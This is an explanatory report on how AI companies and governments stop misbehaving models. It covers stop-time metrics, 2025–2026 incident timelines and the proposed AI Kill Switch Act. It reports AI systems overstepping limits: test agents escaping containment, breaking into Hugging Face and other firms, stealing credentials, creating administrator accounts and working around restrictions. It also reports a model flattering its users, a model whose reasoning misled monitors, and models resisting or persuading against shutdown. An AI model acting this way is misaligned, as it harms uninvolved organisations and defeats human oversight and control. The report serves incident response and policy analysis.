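A company should keep the same few measures for drills and real incidents, so that it can compare them:

- Time to stop, from the start of the fault to the last harmful action in an outside record, with detection, decision and propagation logged separately. The worst result matters more than the average.
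- Share of instances reached, counted against a list that the stop software did not produce.
- Actions completed after the order to stop, and the tool or job behind each one.
- Time for the person on duty to respond to an unannounced call at night.
- Share of the normal workload that the fallback handled, and for how long.
- Needless stops, and what each one cost.
- Changes to the system since the last successful full test.

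Shortening the time to stop can increase the number of needless stops. Axios reports that when OpenAI's monitoring raises an alarm about an agent, responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This limits how long people can deliberate, but it also causes a needless stop whenever they can't identify a false alarm in time. A company that tracked only its stop times would miss these needless stops. If a company has agreed to stop on weak evidence, a year without any needless stops suggests that staff are waiting until they are sure.

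## How stopping went in the incidents of 2025 and 2026

AI companies that have published times for real incidents usually took days or months to notice what a model was doing, but only hours to start halting it. The main exception was at OpenAI in June 2026, when staff learned of misbehaving agents within about a day but let them run for another eight days. Nearly all these times come from the companies whose models were at fault.

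### Two chatbots in public use

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its flagship model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users complained, and OpenAI began rolling it back on April 28. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the earlier version back overnight and that paying users would get it later on April 29.

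OpenAI took up to three days to notice the problem and decide to act, and about one more to roll back the model. Only OpenAI could do this. ChatGPT stayed available on the earlier version, so the rollback disrupted users little, but it came too late for anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had also raised concerns about the new version before the launch, but the company released it anyway, according to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025). Delaying the update at that stage would have been the easiest way to stop it.

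Elon Musk's company xAI had to act faster with Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI changed some of the software around the model, accidentally restoring old instructions. Grok began posting antisemitic messages and praising Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said the fault had made the bot susceptible to extremist views in other people's posts.

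Users seem to have alerted xAI to the posts, since an early company statement thanked them for helping it find such problems quickly, as quoted in Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. xAI took Grok offline on July 8 and deleted many of the posts, The Post Millennial reports, but screenshots survived. The language model did not cause the fault, so xAI could keep it and repair the software around it.

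The faulty Grok update was active for 16 hours, according to the xAI statement in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). That total includes the time taken to notice the problem, decide to remove the update and remove it, so it doesn't show which step took longest.

Users could see both chatbots' mistakes, and both companies could return to an earlier setup. Neither company had to deal with an agent's queued jobs or stolen credentials. The best-documented agent incidents of 2026 come from tests and internal use, where no customers saw them happen.

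### Warnings at OpenAI before July

OpenAI tests how well its unreleased models can hack by running them as agents in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off. In July 2026, agents in these tests broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's later technical report, staff had seen signs of trouble since late May, when a team observed an agent exchanging messages with other agents through an internal server and reaching the internet without permission.

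On June 26, agents took control of that server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, one of the hacking tests. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop.

Agents kept using the server heavily until an outage late on July 4, eight days after the first alert, forced them to stop. OpenAI took the server offline the next day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

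The advice on June 27 is hard to defend, even without hindsight. Pausing an internal test would have inconvenienced only a few researchers, and the staff already knew that agents were using the server in ways nobody had intended.

OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and within about a day agents had found another way onto the internet. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the agents' messages to one another mattered. OpenAI had also trained one of the tested models during the weeks when those messages were circulating, and rebuilding the server could not remove anything the model had learned from them.

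### The break-in at Hugging Face

Agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday, July 11. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, dates the discovery to "earlier this week", so the company probably took between one and five days to notice. Its detection system, which uses a language model to sort security signals, flagged the intrusion. Staff removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. OpenAI's chronology lists no activity at Hugging Face after July 13.

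On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19 at 12:03 UTC and was about agents attacking its internal systems. Incident responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as access keys, from OpenAI's systems and created an administrator account. They also solved the task OpenAI had set them, three minutes before the responders began stopping the runs.

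The connection between the two investigations emerged on July 20, when OpenAI's responders contacted Hugging Face after finding its credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials.

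The stop on July 19 therefore did nothing to end the break-in, which had been over for six days. It did end the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but the company needed several more stops:

| Date | What OpenAI stopped | What it had not yet dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| July 19 | Active ExploitGym runs, from 17:37 UTC | The agent's new administrator account, which lasted until 00:55 |
| July 20 | All new ExploitGym runs, 311 message areas and 22 administrator accounts | Other work using the same research models |
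| July 23 | All work that staff knew to be using that family of models | A little-used version of the model |
| July 25 | All training and inference for the main research model and models derived from it | The same little-used version |
| July 29 | The little-used version | The commercial GPT-5.6 Sol, which stayed available with its safeguards |

Staff had reported that everything in that family was shut down, but the last version surfaced six days later. An independent list of running copies might have shown that the shutdown was incomplete.

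OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and in June nobody did. The 30-minute rule for pausing after an alarm matters more. On July 19, it would have required a pause by 12:33, two hours before the first theft of secrets in that day's chronology. It would also have required a pause on June 27, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

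OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert, although someone did answer in June. The company plans to set out who has the right to pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart.

### What Anthropic found in its old tests

OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21, and two days later Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. On the first day of the review, the company found signs of internet access and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

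The review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering transcripts for an outside investigator. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic reports widening the search to about 481 million transcripts and finding no other case of similar severity.

The runs in these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so most or all of them had ended long before anyone noticed.

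In one incident, the model itself stopped after it concluded that its target was real. That was partly luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack. In the January incident, a model broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Giving a test agent a reliable way to quit is an easy precaution, though a company shouldn't depend on the agent using it.

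An outside organisation made the fastest stop in any of these cases. PyPI, the main public library of Python software, automatically removed a malicious package about an hour after Claude Mythos 5 published it. By then, 15 systems had downloaded and run the package. The model used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database, and removing the package could not make those credentials safe again.

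Anthropic later tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that can block an action as it happens did so reliably. But monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI case, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

Anthropic also needed time to work out why the models had behaved this way. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September, it had concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

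The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5. It had deliberately given the model internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own report on August 4 and no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

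Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. Meta's model entered one company's systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and Google's entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

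Some unintended actions involve no hacking. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing.

The police did not know about the tip until 81 days later, when Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them, so it did not divert an investigation. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

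A stop control could have prevented the tip only by acting before the model submitted the form, because submitting it completed the action and left nothing to halt. A rule requiring a person to approve any form sent to a real organisation would have suited this case better than an emergency switch.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip as one of several unintended actions. In other cases, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and these cases much less severe than the break-ins. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

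Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This contains the models without switching them off, but will make some tests less realistic. The suspension doesn't apply to Claude's use inside the company, which the report also concerns and where an agent may need the internet to do its job.

### Whether noticing took longer than stopping

The first two rows of this table are public chatbot cases, and the rest come from tests. The start of each case is the earliest relevant event that the company has dated.

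| Case | From the start to noticing | From noticing to the stop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Up to 3 days, including the decision | About 1 day for the rollback |
| Grok | Unknown, within a total of 16 hours | Unknown, within the same 16 hours |
| OpenAI's agents in June | About 1 day | 8 days |
| OpenAI's agents in July | 11.5 days | 5.5 hours to begin, 10 days to shut down the last known version |
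| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | At least 12 weeks | Evaluations stopped the same day |
| Anthropic's January incident | At least 6 months | Evaluations already stopped in July |
| Police tip | Up to 81 days | Nothing left to stop |

In the tests, noticing the activity usually took much longer than halting it. OpenAI's agents had internet access for 11.5 days in July before the alert that led to a stop. If responders had halted them the moment the alert arrived, the whole period would have been only about 2% shorter. The two Anthropic break-ins support the same conclusion, but they provide little evidence about stopping speed because nobody had to interrupt a model during an attack.

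In OpenAI's June case, by contrast, the monitoring worked within about a day, but the decision took more than a week. Knight Capital's staff also had warnings that they did not act on. Better detection would have helped either company only if it also changed how people responded to warnings.

The time a stop takes also depends on whether it means ending the active runs or shutting down every version of the model. OpenAI's responders started ending the active runs within hours but took ten days to find and shut down the last version of the research model. Measured to that final shutdown, stopping took almost as long as noticing the problem. A company that needs to withdraw a model completely, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026, should expect to spend time finding every copy.

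The chatbot timelines have too little detail to settle the question. The GPT-4o dates are consistent with slow noticing, but the published times don't separate how long it took to notice the problem from how long it took to decide what to do. These cases also don't show how quickly an ordinary business would stop its own agent. The shop's customers and clerks might spot a duplicate refund within minutes, but the shop probably has fewer security staff than OpenAI.

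Companies also tend to publish serious incidents, so small ones that someone stopped in five minutes may be missing. This would make companies look slower to notice incidents than they usually are. Incidents that nobody has noticed yet are missing too, which makes companies look faster. There could be many of these, since Anthropic might not have found its three incidents in July without OpenAI's disclosure.

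Attributing the attack caused a separate delay. Hugging Face knew by July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not whose model was behind it. OpenAI, which controlled the model, did not know about its role. The companies were in contact on July 17 but needed three more days and an unrelated alert to make the connection.

Even the shorter delays were long compared with the speed of the agents. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems for 13 hours over a weekend. The company has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

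### Who was harmed and whether they could stop the model

The chatbot incidents mainly harmed users and the people Grok insulted, while the tests harmed organisations that had not agreed to take part. The agents copied four private code repositories from Hugging Face, along with credentials and some internal data. One of Anthropic's models attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

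None of these organisations could stop the model itself, and they could protect their own systems only if they noticed the intrusion. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations in its July report and reached two, neither of which had detected the intrusion.

Hugging Face noticed the attack but had no one it could ask to stop the agent. It thought the attacker might be using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If Hugging Face could identify a commercial model's provider, that provider could cut off access, but an open-weight model may have no provider able to do so. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police, but a criminal investigation is unlikely to stop an agent within hours.

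Commercial AI services hindered Hugging Face's response. Its staff wanted to use a language model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what they said would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and vet such a model before an incident.

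Developers could make themselves easier to reach by sending their test agents' traffic through internet addresses registered in the developers' names, with a telephone number that someone answers at night. This would help more in an accident like the Philadelphia tip than in the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents relayed much of their traffic through other companies' services.

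## Responding to a government order to shut a model down

In these incidents, the company running the model usually decided when to stop it. A government can also force a stop, as the United States did in June 2026 when the Commerce Department used an export law to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, Anthropic said the department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored the models.

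The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would create a power designed for such cases. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. By late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants the House to pass the bill before the current Congress ends in January, when it would otherwise lapse. If it does lapse, he will be well placed to reintroduce it as a member of the new Democratic majority's leadership.

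### What the bill would require

Lieu's office published the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in a version dated July 13. It would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days from enactment to write rules for the companies it covers. Those companies would have to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference;
- terminate users' access;
- suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department has identified as a risk;
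- shut the model down.

All four abilities concern the model and its users. The bill does not mention an agent's credentials, queued jobs or child processes, so a company could have all four abilities and still leave an agent's work running. It also does not require a stop to be tested or completed within a set time. The department could add such details in its rules, and it would have to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days.

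In an emergency, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use any of these abilities. The procedure has few deadlines for the government:

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report a covered incident | Company | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Determine that a covered incident has occurred, and issue an order | Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | None |
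| Preserve the weights and telemetry, notify operators and users, and confirm compliance | Company | As soon as practicable |
| Verify compliance by audit, telemetry, inspection or other forensic review | Department | None |
| Ask the department to reconsider | Company | 48 hours after the order |
| Decide on that request | Department | 5 days, after which silence counts as a refusal |
| Ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order | Company | 60 days after the order |

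A request for reconsideration does not suspend the order, so a company that received a mistaken one might wait a week for an answer and then get none. The order also has no expiry date, and the bill contains no procedure for lifting it once the danger has passed.

A company that broke the rules could face fines of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger figure is about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company the bill would cover. But a company whose model earned more than $7.3 billion a year would lose more in sales by obeying a full shutdown than it would pay in fines for defying one. The government could still ask a court to enforce the order.

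Another provision weakens the penalties further. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose kill switch failed during an emergency might therefore owe nothing if it repaired the switch in that time. This gives companies little reason to look for defects before an emergency, though the rule is reasonable for a lapse such as a missing form.

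### Which companies the bill would cover

The bill covers AI systems whose training used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies only if the company offers the technology to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the $500 million threshold as revenue from a model, not the company's total revenue.

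Suppose a start-up launches its first model in March 2027 and earns $2 billion from it by December. The start-up earned nothing from the model in 2026, so the bill would not cover it until January 2028. An established company would probably already be covered because of an older model. The department would have to update the definitions every year and could use an update to close this gap, but until then the start-up's model might be just as dangerous as an established company's.

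The bill also applies to companies that operate a system incorporating a covered model. A large software firm that rents a model and resells it inside its own product could therefore need its own way to stop the model. An ordinary online shop's revenue would fall far below the bill's threshold.

### Which incidents would justify an order

POLITICO's preview of the bill, reproduced in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), described a power over models that the government considers too dangerous. The text is narrower, because the Secretary must determine that a covered incident has already occurred. There are four kinds:

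- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

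Only one of the four categories requires harm, so the government could act before a disaster. But the last category is very broad: a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug arguably pursues an unintended goal. No sensible official would shut a model down for that, and the bill requires a proportionate response, but the 15-day reporting duty has no similar limit. Read literally, it could overwhelm the department with reports of minor misbehaviour.

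### Whether the Hugging Face break-in would have counted

An incident of any of the four kinds counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal hacking test, so the exclusion could rule out an order over that incident, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced.

A lawyer for the government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, and that the activity on Hugging Face's servers was no longer red-teaming because those servers were outside any environment OpenAI controlled. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define or limit to controlled environments. A hacking exercise with set tasks is still structured when its containment fails. On the plainest reading, the exclusion applies and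 the government could not have ordered a stop.

One of the models was unreleased, which Broadband Breakfast considers a second obstacle because it reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. The bill's text is less clear. Availability is part of the definition of a covered company, but the definition of covered technology depends only on computing cost. An unreleased model may therefore count if its company already sells another one.

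Even without the exclusion, the government would have had to show that the break-in fell into one of the four categories. The agents were trying to solve the task OpenAI had set, so OpenAI could have argued that it intended the goal and only failed to foresee how the agents would pursue it. Evidence that the agents had evaded monitoring or altered safety restrictions would have made the government's case easier to make.

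The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the bill as addressing the problems this incident caused. The bill would require OpenAI to be able to stop its models. OpenAI could already do that, but it had not noticed what its agents were doing. Congress could fix the definition of an incident by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the controlled environment. Companies could then still provoke bad behaviour in the laboratory, but an escape would count as an incident.

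### What "shut down" can mean once the weights are public

The bill does not define "shut down", though the meaning is fairly clear for a model that runs only on its provider's servers. If the provider has also published the weights, it can stop its own servers, remove the download and ask other sites to remove theirs, but it can't stop people from running the copies they already have. It could truthfully confirm to the Secretary only that its own service had ended.

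Lieu told CNBC in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called them a difficult problem because people can change a downloaded model however they like. The bill contains no explicit exemption for these models, but it covers companies that offer a model through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", which probably leaves out a company that only publishes weights. A company that also sells access to its model could still be covered for that access.

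California's legislature addressed this problem in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as ending the model's training and the operation of the model and its derivatives, but only those the developer controlled. Developers can meet that requirement, and the department could adopt the definition in its rules, but a full shutdown may still leave thousands of copies running outside the developer's control.

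### Other proposals and existing powers

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The same criticism applies to the $100 million threshold in H.R. 9917. Under Newsom's executive order of September 18, 2026, a group of experts will study whether to mandate a shutoff and will also look at independent audits, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study. Another proposal before them would place independent reviewers inside AI companies.

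Federal law could override parts of whatever California decides. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan House bill, would stop states from adding significant requirements for AI developers on incident reporting, outside audits and risk disclosure. Those restrictions would threaten the independent reviewers more directly than they would threaten a shutoff requirement. In November, one of the bill's sponsors published a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws offering more protection, but Broadband Breakfast found no bill text matching the summary.

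Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch but would let the companies decide when to use it. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the request, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The Senate has therefore not voted on the bill's substance.

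*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a different draft, from Senate negotiators, that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. None of these bills seemed close to a vote that month. The Virginia Democrat Mark Warner told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

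Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make any commitments the provider offers there binding. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, 3% is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the highest American penalty. Article 93 has no emergency timetable like the one in H.R. 9917, so it is better suited to a long dispute over a risky model than to an agent that is currently breaking into servers.

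In *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, Hale (2026) reported in September that the UK government, by contrast, had rejected calls for a kill switch. The quotation in the title refers to superintelligences created in the US and reflects a real limit on what a smaller country can do. Britain could order a company to stop serving British users, but the model would keep running abroad.

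### Whether the state should be able to order a stop

A company that stops its model bears the losses from the outage, while much of the harm from keeping it running may fall on others. The company therefore has reason to wait for stronger evidence than the public would want. A government that weighs both the outage and the harm to others could order a stop sooner.

Supporters of H.R. 9917 also say it is uncertain whether companies can stop their own models. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, argues that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, another campaign group, wants the government to have the power to shut down AI systems that threaten national security. Rep. Ted Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to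 shut models down. That result fits both Kennedy's bill and Lieu's, because it concerns whether a switch should exist, not who should control it.

OpenAI staff let agents run for eight days after an alert on June 27, which supports the claim that companies delay. But an official might not have done better. Even if the bill had applied to internal tests, a report would have been due 15 days after the alert, on July 12, a week after an outage stopped the agents. The power to order a stop would be more useful against harm that continues for weeks, or a company that refuses to act, than against a fast incident that only the company can see.

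Jeff Charles, writing for the conservative site Townhall, warned that the government could shut down AI technology "on a whim", in an article that WCBM republished as *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* (2026). As safeguards, the bill requires the Secretary to find that a covered incident has occurred, consult two other officials, keep the response proportionate and report to Congress. A court can also review the order.

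These safeguards are weaker than they look. The two officials the Secretary must consult belong to the same administration and can't veto the order. The loss-of-control category is broad enough for a hostile official to use as a pretext. The company must obey while it appeals, and the bill sets no deadline for the court or for the report to Congress. If orders expired after, say, seven days unless a judge extended them, the government could still respond quickly, but it would be much harder to punish a company for political reasons.

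An honest mistake could also do serious damage. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the bill raises continuity concerns for businesses. When writing its rules, the department would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether companies should be able to move dependent work to a backup. An emergency order, however, only has to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. A sensible decision would also weigh the harm from the outage, since a hospital might lose its software because of an incident at a bank.

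Paul raised a related objection to Kennedy's bill, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. The revenue and computing thresholds in H.R. 9917 would exempt most such software from needing its own switch, but a doctor could still lose the software if the government shut down the model it runs on.

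Concerns about foreign competition are harder to answer. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that developers who can stop their agents will win customers' trust and enter riskier markets. That is a good argument for developers having a way to stop their agents, but customers may feel differently if a government can order a stop without warning. Some might move to an open-weight model that no provider can stop, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

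Requiring companies to maintain and test a shutdown mechanism is therefore easier to justify than this particular power to order a shutdown. Kennedy's approach avoids political misuse but does not remove the incentive to delay. If Congress wants to remove that incentive, the government needs some power to order shutdowns, preferably with an expiry date, a quick hearing and a duty to weigh the harm the outage would cause.

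### The first 48 hours of an order

Suppose H.R. 9917 has become law, and the Secretary orders a provider to shut down a model that hid some of its actions from monitoring software while working for customers. Thousands of businesses use the model, including several hospitals.

| Time since the order | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| 0 to 15 minutes | Records the time and calls the department on a number it already holds to confirm that the order is genuine |
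| 15 to 30 minutes | A lawyer and the duty engineer agree which versions of the model and which actions the order covers |
| 30 minutes | Suspends all routine deletion of logs and seals a copy of the weights |
| 45 minutes | Tells hospitals and other safety-critical customers to switch to their fallbacks |
| 1 hour | Blocks new requests at the gateway and halts the agents it hosts |
| 2 hours | Saves the remaining evidence and stops the inference servers |
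| 3 hours | Notifies all other operators and users of the order and how it affects them |
| 3 to 20 hours | Searches for other running copies, using the cloud hosts' records, and checks for queued jobs and live credentials |
| 24 hours | Confirms to the department what it has stopped and how it checked |
| 24 to 40 hours | Gathers evidence and decides whether to ask for a change to the order |
| 44 hours | Files the request, four hours before the deadline |

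The initial call protects against forged orders. Once companies have to obey shutdown orders, a convincing fake becomes an easy way to take a competitor's service offline. The provider should agree with the department in advance on contacts and an authentication method, because searching for the right telephone number would waste the first hour.

The lawyer may find that the provider can't carry out the order as written, as happened when Anthropic was told to bar only foreign nationals. A provider should know beforehand whether it can block by account, country, product or type of use. If the order names a group the provider can't identify, it can propose the closest group it can identify and ask the department to accept that substitute before it cuts off everyone.

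Warning the hospitals before stopping the servers carries some risk because the model keeps running for another 15 minutes in this example. "As soon as practicable" probably allows this delay, but the provider should tell the department what it is doing and get its written agreement. If the model were attacking someone, the provider should stop it immediately and telephone the hospitals at the same time.

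The provider has a duty to preserve the weights, even if its engineers would rather delete a dangerous model, because investigators need them to reproduce what the model did. A thief could steal and run the sealed copy, so the provider should keep it offline and allow very few people to open it.

Confirming the shutdown needs the most care. OpenAI's staff reported in July 2026 that they had shut down a whole family of models, but another version surfaced six days later. A provider that makes the same mistake under H.R. 9917 will have made a false statement to the department, which an audit may expose. It is safer for the provider to confirm what has stopped, list the places it is still searching, and send an update when the search is complete.

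The provider will probably not understand the incident after two days, so a request that depends on a full explanation is likely to fail. It could argue that the event happened during a structured test, if that is true. It could also ask for a narrower measure, such as disabling the model's tools while allowing it to answer hospital staff's questions. The narrower measure is easier to support because the provider can show that the restriction works. The provider has up to 60 days to go to court, but if the outage could ruin it, its lawyers should start on the first day to prepare a request to suspend the order.

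Until Congress passes a bill, an American order will rest on some other law, as it did in June, and its deadlines will differ. The lawyer has to find out which law the government is using before anyone relies on a 48-hour timetable. The technical work is much the same under any law.

Customers should prepare too. TechTarget advises technology chiefs to consider intervention capabilities in their contracts with AI vendors. The online shop could ask its provider to warn it of any government order as early as the law allows, and to say which model the shop may switch to. It should also ask what happens to its agent's queued refunds, because they could remain in the shop's own scheduler even after the provider has fully complied with an order.

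## Stopping a model that resists or runs outside the operator's reach

A shutdown order works only if the company receiving it can halt the model. The company may be unable to do so if the model resists or if a copy is running on machines that nobody responsible controls. A company that runs the model on its own servers can largely avoid the first problem by using controls that don't need the model's cooperation, but nobody has a reliable solution to the second.

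### Controls that don't need the model's cooperation

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites experiments in which models interfered with attempts to shut them down. An operator doesn't need to know how often a particular model would do this, as long as at least one stop control works whatever the model does.

| Control | Does the model have to comply? | What the control depends on |
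|---|---|---|
| A message telling the agent to stop | Yes | The model reads the message and obeys it |
| A trained rule to accept shutdown | Yes | The training holds in this situation |
| An agent's check for its own mistakes | Yes | The model judges its own conduct correctly |
| A request to record its work and exit | Only until the deadline | Separate software ends the process when time runs out |
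| Blocking the agent's tools or network | No | Every action passes through the block |
| Revoking credentials | No | The agent holds no others |
| Ending processes, stopping servers or cutting power | No | The operator has found every copy |

An agent with enough access can still defeat controls that work without its cooperation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents created an administrator account on the company's own systems, and an account like that might let an agent lift a block or restart a server. The stop controls therefore need credentials that no agent can access.

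The person operating the kill switch is another weak point. Gruetzemacher lists persuasion among the ways a contained system might avoid removal. The shop's duty engineer should therefore not consult the agent about whether to stop it.

### Microsoft's draft rule on accepting shutdown

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for the models it builds itself (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). Microsoft wants the 37-page draft, called the Humanist AI Code of Conduct, to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

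Microsoft's draft code of conduct requires a model to accept shutdown and puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and completing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model that can't finish a task within the rules should let the task fail. This rule would have been useful in several of the 2026 incidents, in which Claude models worked around restrictions to complete their tasks. At publication, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

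A written rule on shutdown gives developers a target for training and testers something to measure. Testers could order 1,000 shutdowns in varied situations and count the refusals. If there were none, the refusal rate would be below about 0.3% at 95% confidence, by the rule of three, though only for situations like the ones tested. The written rule also settles in advance what a model should do when it is instructed both to finish a task and to stop.

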